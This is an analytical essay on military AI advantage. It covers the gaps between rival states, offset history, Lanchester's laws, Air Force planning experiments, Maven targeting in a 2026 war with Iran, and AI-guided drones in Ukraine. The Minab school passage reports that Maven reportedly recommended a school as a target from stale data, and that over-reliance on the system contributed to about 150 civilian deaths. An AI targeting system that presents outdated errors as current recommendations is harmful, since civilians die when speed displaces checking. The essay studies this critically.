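# Military AI and the gap between rival states: how defence planners reason about advantage and about restricting a rival's computing power

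## What do defence planners mean by an AI advantage and an AI gap?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting drone footage and suggesting targets to planning campaigns and routine paperwork. Over roughly the last decade, the United States and its allies have come to believe that a country can be ahead or behind in military AI, and that being behind is dangerous. The United States has acted on that belief by pushing AI into its own forces and, since 2022, by restricting China's access to the advanced chips on which the most capable AI runs. How officials get from the first policy to the second is not obvious, partly because they use "advantage" and "gap" to mean several different things in their speeches and strategies.

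### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), known until 2025 as the Department of Defense, issued a six-page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In it, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Pentagon's senior leaders and the commanders of American forces around the world to make the armed forces "AI-first". Two related memoranda went out the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for military contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

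Hegseth argued that AI will change the character of war within ten years and that private companies are driving the change at an increasing pace. He said the United States already leads its adversaries in bringing the technology into its forces and has to build on that lead. He called this a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He meant this literally, and officials are to treat the time a change takes to reach the troops and the rate at which units adopt it as the variables that decide the outcome. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he gave the department's digital and AI office 30 days to define its measures of deployment speed.

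The strategy relies on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under one named leader. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, to help commanders run battles. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into new weapons within hours, and Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a phrase Hegseth did not explain. The last two are for office work as much as for combat. Enterprise Agents automates paperwork, and GenAI.mil gives about three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial AI models. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI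 Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among these models.

Each project had six months to deliver something to real users, and every service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects. An office that refuses to hand over data has seven days to justify the refusal, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not law. Exercises that leave AI out may lose funding. Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he considered moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

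He also promised heavy spending on computing power, but every order in the document concerns American forces and data centres, and none concerns anyone else's chips. The strategy is entirely about speeding up American progress rather than slowing a rival's.

### The basic vocabulary

A force multiplier is a capability that increases a force's fighting strength without adding people or weapons. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) quote an early official use of the phrase in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*. In 1981 Harold Brown, then US defence secretary, told Congress that superior technology could make up for an enemy's numbers, so the United States did not need to match it tank for tank.

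AI is supposed to multiply force mainly by speeding up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the President and Congress, described the usual process in the *AI and Warfare* chapter of its 2021 report. A sensor detects something, and the data pass from person to person until they reach an aircraft, ship or gun that can shoot. The commission expected AI to take over some of the intermediate steps, and later to replace this sequence with a network connecting many sensors and weapons at once.

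A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by having computers process enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Using the trained model, for example to analyse a satellite picture or answer a staff officer's question, is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Inference requires it every time the model is used, so a country may have enough compute to train an excellent model but too little for its whole army to use it.

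### Three gaps under one name

Hegseth listed American advantages in "AI computing" and "model innovation", and elsewhere claimed a lead in "integrating this technology". A country can be strong in one of these three areas and weak in another.

- The model gap is the difference in ability between two states' best AI models. People often express it as months of lag.
- The compute gap is the difference in the processing power that two states can use for AI.
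- The fielding gap is the difference in how much working AI two armed forces have in the hands of trained units.

Norland and Sudland are two invented countries. Norland's companies have the best model in the world, eight months ahead of anything in Sudland, and five times Sudland's compute. But Norland's army has spent two years on security approvals, and only three headquarters may use a model, which is an old one. Sudland's model is plainly worse, but every brigade staff has it, and officers have practised with it in each exercise for a year and learned which of its answers to distrust. Norland therefore leads on models and compute but trails on fielding, and if the two went to war next month, its army would get little use from its companies' better model.

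Norland's leaders might respond by cutting off Sudland's supply of chips. That could widen their lead in compute, and perhaps in models, but it would not speed up the approvals that are delaying their own army. Distinguishing the three gaps matters in practice because each has its own remedy, and someone speaking about "the AI gap" can use evidence about one to argue for a policy that acts on another.

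The gaps influence one another. Sudland could put most of its scarce compute into a single training effort and nearly catch up with Norland's best model, but then be unable to run its own model for more than a handful of units. A large gap in usable AI would remain even though the model gap was small. A lead in chipmaking is different from a lead in compute, because a country that designed the best chips and sold them freely to everyone could have no compute gap at all. In *Semiconductors* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group that continues the commission's work, judged with high confidence that the United States leads China in chips, and it treated American export controls as evidence of that strength.

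Whether a military is ahead or behind in AI depends on what it is compared with. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, holds that the department has historically deployed too little AI. Hegseth claimed a lead in the same area, but he was comparing American forces with foreign ones, whereas Michael was comparing what the department did with what it could have done using technology already available to it. Both can be right, because an army can be ahead of its rivals and well behind its own country's businesses.

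### Where the idea comes from

American planners have used technology before to counter a stronger or larger enemy, and they call this an offset strategy. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its main allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought matching those forces would cripple the American economy, so he threatened nuclear retaliation instead. The threat weakened as the Soviets built up their own nuclear arsenal, because few people could believe the United States would start a nuclear war over a limited attack.

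In the 1970s Brown's Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. According to Gentile and colleagues, it planned to use them to destroy the second wave of a Soviet-led invasion before it reached the front. Armoured units had suffered losses of up to half in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which showed how vulnerable tanks were to modern weapons. Andrew Marshall, a strategist in the same circle, thought the effort would also strain the Soviet economy if the Soviets tried to keep up.

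The third attempt began in 2014 under Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who focused mainly on AI and autonomous machines. China and Russia had acquired long-range missiles and air defences that could keep American forces from reaching a war in Asia or Europe, which was now a bigger problem than being outnumbered. The Pentagon had driven much of the innovation behind the earlier offsets, but AI was coming from commercial companies, many of which had little interest in selling to the military.

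When a technology multiplies a force's effectiveness, the advantage it gives depends on the gap between the two sides' multipliers. Suppose one side has 1,000 tanks and the other 3,000, and that strength equals numbers times effectiveness. The smaller side needs tanks three times as effective to draw level. If the larger side then acquires the same technology, the ratio of strength returns to one to three, though both armies are better than before. A planner can therefore learn very little from one side's multiplier alone. The smaller side needs an even larger advantage under the "square law" that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. This law applies where every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Numbers then count by their square, so a force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the effectiveness per unit.

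It is harder to judge how well offsets work than the usual story suggests. "First Offset" and "Second Offset" are largely later labels, which Work and his colleagues promoted to win support for their own programme. Gentile and colleagues point out that no Soviet invasion ever tested either strategy. Precision weapons did heavy damage to Iraqi armour in 1991, but Iraq was much weaker than the opponent the planners had in mind, so the war is fair evidence that the weapons work and weaker evidence that the strategy does.

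In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) questioned whether AI is an area of lasting American advantage, since the best work is commercial and China, unlike the Soviet Union, is part of the same world economy. He also noted that a technology available to both sides may help one more than the other. American forces overseas depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and large stockpiles of supplies. If AI makes precision weapons better at hitting such concentrated targets, and everyone has it, China might use it to offset American military strengths.

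### The 2021 commission

Work later helped lead the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* expressed a version of Hasik's worry, warning that the United States could lose the military-technical superiority it had enjoyed since the Cold War, and that China and Russia both believed AI would let them offset American strength. The term "offset", previously used for American strategy, now described what rivals might do to the United States.

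To support the warning, the commissioners cited General Joseph Dunford, who as the country's top military officer had told the Senate in 2017 that American forces would lose the ability to project power within five years. Predictions like this are hard to judge for accuracy, because the commissioners made their warning conditional on current trends continuing, and such testimony is meant to get Congress to change those trends.

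Most of their remedies addressed fielding. They found that the Pentagon was far behind the commercial sector and that most service members used powerful computers for slides, spreadsheets and email. They wanted the foundations for AI across the department in place by 2025. They also asked for at least $8 billion a year for AI research and development. Their staff estimated core AI spending at about $1.5 billion a year, but warned that the budget data left a wide margin of error.

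According to NSCAI, five things would decide who has the advantage: the amount and quality of a military's data, its algorithms, the networks it connects, the AI-enabled weapons it fields, and the concepts by which it fights. Critics thought the commission gave AI too much weight. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* says an earlier draft had a distinct Cold War character and portrayed AI as settling the outcome of future conflicts. The final text partly supports the critics. The commissioners denied that any single weapon or technology would be decisive, but all five items on their list are AI or things that support it, and the list omits ammunition, shipyards and recruits.

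Compute, also absent from that list, comes up in the half of the report about economic and technological competition. There, according to its chapter summaries, NSCAI's *The Final Report* argues that leadership in AI depends on leadership in microelectronics, and that the United States should stay at least two generations of chips ahead of potential adversaries. Work said at the launch, in remarks that WestExec reproduces, that the country already had such a lead. He added that it was 110 miles from being two generations behind, because so much of the world's hardware came from Taiwan and China might absorb the island.

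### Britain and NATO

British planners reason the same way. In his foreword to the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), John Healey, then defence secretary, wrote that whoever gets new technology to their armed forces quickest will win. Hegseth made the same point seven months later with "speed wins". The review's three outside authors called counts of people and equipment an outdated measure of military power. They also hoped that an Army project that uses AI to find and strike targets would become a "force multiplier" once shared with allies.

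The best-known number in the review is a tenfold increase in the British Army's lethality ("10x more lethal"). The reviewers set this as the aim of a new way of fighting on land that would combine surveillance, AI and long-range firepower. Healey's foreword turned the aim into a pledge and listed AI as one of several means of achieving it, alongside extra soldiers and armour, longer-range missiles, better air defence and swarms of land drones. The tenfold figure therefore cannot be an estimate of what AI adds, because much of the list is simply more soldiers and equipment. A force multiplier is supposed to make a force more effective without adding either.

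It is also unclear what one would measure. Asked about the target during a visit to troops, Healey said it meant seeing the enemy from further away, deciding faster how to hit them and striking harder (Forces News, *Defence Secretary John Healey tries out latest military tech*). That describes a better kill chain fairly well but gives no unit for measuring it. *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* (2025), from the London defence institute RUSI, criticised the lack of hard targets in the review generally. Even on the generous reading that every soldier becomes ten times as effective, Lanchester's square law implies that the Army could match a force only a little over three times its size.

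Britain's pressing problem is getting new equipment into service. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) says that adversaries deploy new equipment in the time Britain takes to draft a requirement. In response, the review proposed a three-month limit for contracts on fast-moving commercial technology. The government has since produced an investment plan to fund its ambitions, but the House of Lords Library reports continuing doubts about whether the money is sufficient and delivery quick enough.

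NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 is more cautious in tone. In it, the allies repeated their principles for responsible use, including lawfulness and reliability. The American memorandum of 2026 is much less patient in tone about such principles. But the allies also called it vital to use the new AI technologies "as soon as possible". They wanted to reduce the risk that potential adversaries and strategic competitors would exploit allied technology, and to safeguard their own access to "vital components". The strategy therefore combines moving fast with keeping technology from rivals, though it doesn't mention chips. China's armed forces have a corresponding concept, "intelligentised warfare", in which AI shapes command, sensing and weapons.

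### From the battlefield to the chip licence

None of this explains why a government worried about war should refuse an export licence (official permission to sell a controlled item abroad) for a computer chip. Officials seldom set out the whole argument in one place. The argument, as reconstructed from their statements, has five claims, which later sections test.

1. AI makes armed forces substantially stronger.
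2. A rival's lead in military AI would be dangerous.
3. Frontier models feed military systems, so that a lead in models becomes, in time, a lead in military AI.
4. Compute largely decides who has frontier models.
5. Denying a rival compute works, and at an acceptable cost.

The British review asserts the first two claims forcefully, and its recommendations don't depend on the others because they are about Britain's own forces. Hegseth relied on the first four, at least implicitly: if frontier models matter in war and depend on compute, then the Pentagon should buy compute and install the latest models. The middle two claims connect the military use of AI to data centres, and they are easy to overlook. Someone could think AI is enormously important in war and still believe that the useful kind consists of small, specialised programs on drones, which need no frontier model. On that view, the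 compute needed to train the largest models has little effect on who wins.

The argument for restrictions needs all five claims to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them sounds. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true and the claims were independent, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance. That figure is only rough, because the claims are probably not independent and most are matters of degree. Restrictions could still be justified at those odds, since governments guard against less likely dangers. But the case would then also depend on the drawbacks of restrictions, which only the last claim addresses. The last claim is also the only one about holding a rival back. A government could accept the other four, spend heavily on its own data centres and keep selling chips to everyone.

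## Does AI make a military force stronger?

AI could strengthen a force by speeding up its decisions, letting each person do more work or control more uncrewed weapons, or making its weapons hit more often. There is evidence for each of these, but its quality varies. The US Air Force has timed human planners against software, an American army corps has rehearsed targeting with a fraction of the usual staff, and people who have worked with Ukrainian drone units have published hit rates. In 2026 the United States also used AI to pick targets very quickly in a war against Iran.

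None of these results measures fighting strength. A staff that plans ten times faster doesn't win ten times as often. Working out the benefit requires a definition of strength, and Lanchester's square law provides a simple one.

### What a multiplier multiplies

The law defines a side's strength as the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. Effectiveness is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units, which depends on how often it fires, how likely a shot is to hit, and how likely a hit is to destroy the target.

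A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because a larger force fires more shots and each of its units draws a smaller share of the enemy's fire. Suppose one side has A units of effectiveness a, and the other has B units of effectiveness b. Each hour, the first side loses bB units and the second loses aA. While both keep fighting, aA² − bB² stays the same because the losses reduce both terms by equal amounts. If this quantity is positive, the first side wins, and it can be used to calculate how many of that side's units survive.

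If a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, 1,000 units facing 1,500 equally effective ones have a strength of 1 million against 2.25 million. The smaller side's units must therefore be 2.25 times as effective to fight to a draw, in which both sides are destroyed. If they are only 1.5 times as effective, the smaller side loses and the enemy keeps 866 units. If they are three times as effective, the smaller side's strength is 3 million against 2.25 million, and it wins with 500 units left, because the difference of 750,000 is three times the square of 500.

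AI might help in ways that affect different parts of this formula. Better accuracy raises effectiveness directly. Faster decisions raise it only if the guns and aircraft were waiting for decisions, since a battery that has run out of shells gains nothing from a quicker staff. Uncrewed weapons add to numbers. If 500 drones each fought as well as a crewed unit, they would bring the smaller side level without any improvement in quality, though in practice few drones fight as well as a tank. Adding numbers isn't strictly force multiplication, but it helps explain why drones appeal to armies that can't recruit enough soldiers.

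The square law assumes that every unit can see and reach every enemy unit, and switches to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. It also assumes that all the units on a side are alike, their effectiveness never changes, no reinforcements arrive and neither side retreats. Real armies hide, dig in, hold troops in reserve and run short of ammunition, and most give up long before they lose their last unit. Lanchester had a second law for battles in which soldiers fight one-to-one or fire blindly into an area. Under that law, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so the smaller side in the example needs just 1.5 times the effectiveness to draw. A network that passed every target to every gun in range would make a battle more like the kind the square law describes, so AI might change which law applies as well as the numbers that go into it.

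Historical tests give the square law modest support. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) closely reproduced daily American troop strength on Iwo Jima, but had no daily figures for the Japanese. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily data from both sides and found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted particularly well. The law is therefore better for checking what a claimed multiplier would imply than for predicting who would win a war.

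### The Air Force's planning experiments

Much of the timed evidence on speed comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week experiment, software teams write planning tools with constant advice from battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces in combat. According to ExecutiveGov, the battle managers in the first round of 2025 worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the battle managers used the new software second.

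The second round, in July 2025, concerned the choice of weapon for a given target. People produced three courses of action, meaning proposed plans for which forces do what, when and how, in about 16 minutes. AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) attributes these figures to Major General Robert Claude. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Finding such errors takes expertise and uses up some of the time that the software saved.

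Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave less dramatic figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said the software was 16 times faster than people and had about the same error rate. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody could read that many, so the battle managers would have had to rely on the software's own ranking. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. The official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), also rated the tools as accurate as people. Claude's complaint and Ohlund's reassurance can both be right if people also make many errors.

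The third round of tests suggests that AI tools can produce battle plans faster than people, and that the best tools produce a higher share of usable ones. In September 2025, six companies and one in-house team built tools that generated whole battle plans for problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

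Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Real performance data for weapons are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people tended to forget it under pressure. The company with the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing and translated the narrative passages into a form its software could use.

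The comparison is also uneven, because the 97% belongs to the best of several tools and the 48% to the people as a group. Presumably the best human team did better than 48% and the average tool did worse than 97%, but Henley's article gives neither figure, nor the number of plans the judges assessed. One American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as about "80% solutions", a good start that people could then finish.

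Some of these caveats also count in favour of AI. In war, tired people face unfamiliar problems and documents they haven't had time to absorb, so a tool that helps most in those conditions is worth having. The companies had also written the software in days. The experiments suggest that AI can already draft plans quickly and well when someone has prepared the data for it. They didn't test whether it can do so with classified data that are incomplete and partly wrong.

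### Why a faster step is not a faster force

Speeding up one step of a process cannot save more time than that step took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. In military planning, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for developing an executable plan. If the whole cycle, from noticing a problem to issuing orders, takes two hours and this step takes 19 minutes, using AI to cut the step to one minute would shorten the cycle to 102 minutes, a saving of 15%. Cutting the step to zero would save only one more minute.

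The value of a 15% time saving depends on what the enemy does. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 110 minutes, a force with a 102-minute cycle can hit it before it moves, but a force with a 120-minute cycle can't. The saving makes no difference if the launcher moves every half hour, because both forces are too slow, or if it never moves, because both can hit it. A general claim that AI speeds up decisions by some factor is therefore of little use for judging military value unless it specifies which enemy action the decisions have to beat.

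In May 2026 the Air Force tried passing data along a chain of software tools from different companies. One tool identified objects in the incoming information, another matched forces to them and a third generated plans. Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This gain is much smaller than the 400-fold figure but more relevant to the speed of a whole force. It is also one officer's estimate after a week of practice, and Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's official account of a further round in July, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or error.

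### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. Soldiers practise finding targets, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units that can fire. Each exercise builds from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets.

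The corps used these exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built by the software company Palantir with contributions from many other firms. It grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work set up in 2017 as part of the third offset. Maven collects images and other data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, and marks possible targets for an analyst to review. It then sends each strike request electronically to the people who must approve it, and then to the unit that will fire. Without it, staff do much of this by hand.

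*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Probasco interviewed participants and watched one development exercise, but doesn't say which measure of performance the comparison used. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, whereas the Maven cell was firing at practice targets. The count of 20 leaves out the engineers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. The hundred-to-one ratio is therefore better read as a sign of a large saving in staff than as a measurement.

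Even if the ratio is accurate, it does not make a force a hundred times stronger. If an army of 150,000 turned 1,980 freed staff into fighters, its numbers would rise by 1.3% and its strength, under the square law, by less than 3%. The more important gain is probably that a small unit can now do work that once needed a large headquarters. Such a unit can move quickly and is harder for an enemy to find. Soldiers rehearsed this with a rocket launcher in the Scarlet Dragon exercise in December 2025. The launcher received target data through Maven while they practised loading it onto an aircraft and driving it off to fire.

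Army leaders want units with Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to leave alone. If 20 people shared that work equally and decided alone, each person would have 72 seconds per target. That is plausibly enough time to judge a tank in an open field, but very little time to find out what a building is used for.

### Maven in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American commanders used Maven on a far larger scale than in any exercise. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan for The Washington Institute, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours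 and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds.

Brennan also describes a benefit outside targeting. The head of Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This may be the clearest gain of the war, because a pilot can act on a warning at once and a missile can hit an aircraft well within half an hour.

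The number of targets is harder to interpret. After the first day, the average fell to about 325 targets a day, a third of the opening rate. One likely reason is that the United States had built up lists of fixed Iranian targets over decades and could strike many of them at once, with or without AI. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same force could have struck without Maven, which is needed to measure AI's share.

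It is also unclear what the strikes achieved. Cooper said that the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking American forces and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Lanchester's model assumes that winning depends only on destroying enemy units, so more strikes must help, but Iran's government had no reason to surrender when the United States ran out of listed targets.

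### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. By late November the Pentagon still had not released the findings of its investigation.

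Reporters have established much of what went wrong. The building once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026). An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a program with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

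AI's role in the Iran school strike is still disputed. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said a fixed site like the Minab base would have come from a list prepared long before the war, whereas the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. They also thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the new walls and the separate entrance.

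Later reports were less favourable to the software and the officers who used it. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several preventable failures, as Torpey reports. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision.

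These accounts are more compatible than they appear. People let the database go out of date, and a program that uses it can then present an old error as a current recommendation to staff who have little time to question it. Working faster can multiply the mistakes. Suppose that one entry in 200 on a target list is wrong. A staff that strikes 100 targets a day and catches four errors in five will hit a wrong target about once every ten days. If it strikes 1,000 a day and has time to catch only one error in five, it will hit four wrong targets every day. Mistakes rise fortyfold when strikes rise tenfold, even though the list is equally accurate, because the staff catches a smaller share of the errors.

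Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In Lewis's experience, unchallenged assumptions often cause such harm, and AI that merely copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error". He also said that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A military can use the time AI saves to check targets, strike more of them, or do some of each. In the opening days of the war, Central Command appears to have used most of that time to strike more targets.

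### Hit rates for drones in Ukraine

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from Ukraine. Both armies use large numbers of small drones that a pilot steers by video into a target. Jamming often breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres, and hills or buildings can block it when the drone drops low, so the pilot loses control just before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target while the link still works, then a small computer on the drone recognises the target in the camera image and steers the rest of the way.

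Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. Each drone would be five times as effective, and if that gain applied to an entire force, it would be enough under the square law to offset an enemy more than twice as numerous.

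The gain from AI guidance depends heavily on how often drones hit their targets without it. In a RUSI study, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Watling and Reynolds (2025) found that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets, which implies a success rate of 20% to 40%. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who fought in a Ukrainian drone team, reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43% of the team's flights hit their targets, or 20% to 30% when aborted missions were included. An AI-guided drone that hits 75% of the time would be five times as effective as an ordinary drone that hits 15% of the time, but only 2.5 times as effective as one that hits 30% of the time.

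None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. A fair test would send guided and unguided drones against similar targets on the same day, with equally skilled pilots and the same level of jamming. Units might also save the more expensive guided drones for clearer shots. A hit doesn't always destroy the target, and Jajcay wrote that most of the targets had already been struck by another weapon. An enemy can also adapt, for example with smoke, nets or decoys. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable resist jamming without any AI, so simpler technology can provide part of what AI guidance offers.

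Even with these reservations, a twofold or threefold gain in hits per drone is large by the standards of military technology. The gain comes directly from the weapon, so slow steps elsewhere in the process don't reduce it as they reduce the benefit of faster planning. The software is small enough to run on a cheap board inside the drone, so this gain doesn't support the argument that military strength depends on the largest AI models.

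### Do tactics and training matter more?

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, has argued for decades that technology matters much less in war than people expect. *Military Power* (2004) argues that firepower has been lethal enough since the First World War to destroy any force that moves in the open. Armies learned to survive by spreading out, using cover, and having some troops pin the enemy down with fire while others advance. Defenders learned to arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves. Biddle calls these methods the "modern system". They are difficult because junior leaders must make good decisions on their own, and infantry, tanks and artillery must work closely together. Each improvement in an enemy's technology does more harm to an army that hasn't mastered these methods, while an army that has can withstand very advanced weapons.

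In this argument technology matters, but how much it matters depends on skill. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) discussed computer simulations of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in which American troops had destroyed an Iraqi force with almost no losses of their own. Simulated American losses rose sharply if the analysts either took away the Americans' advanced equipment or corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, such as poorly dug positions. The lopsided result therefore required both the equipment and the mistakes. If this is right, no single number can describe how much a technology strengthens a force. The same thermal sight helps much more against troops who leave their tanks exposed than against troops who hide them. Lanchester's law can't represent this difference because it treats effectiveness as a fixed property of each unit.

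Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). Both sides had drones, precision weapons and satellite images throughout, yet some offensives advanced quickly and others stalled, depending on how well the defenders had prepared and the attackers fought. Tank losses were heavy but within the historical range. In 1943, for example, Germany lost more tanks than it had owned at the start of the year.

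Others see a break with the past. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024), Mark Milley, formerly the highest-ranking American officer, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired the 2021 commission, argue that autonomous weapons and powerful algorithms will dominate future wars, making the size of an army and the quality of its tanks, ships and jets much less important. They could cite an estimate that Watling and Reynolds made in early 2025, after Biddle's essay, that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

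This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because drones can cause a larger share of casualties without changing who wins. They may have taken over work that artillery used to do, partly because Ukraine was short of shells, while the front moved as slowly as before. Soldiers have responded to drones much as Biddle would expect, by spreading out further and hiding better. But historical averages can't rule out the possibility that cover and dispersion will eventually stop being enough, which may happen if drones keep improving faster than troops can adapt.

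A better argument for a break is that AI can supply some of the skill that fighting requires. Earlier technologies gave soldiers better weapons, but soldiers still had to use them well. In the third DASH round, people did poorly largely because the problems lay outside their training, while the best tool did well without any military training. If software can give an average staff the planning ability of an excellent one, an army could buy some of the skill that Biddle says takes years to learn.

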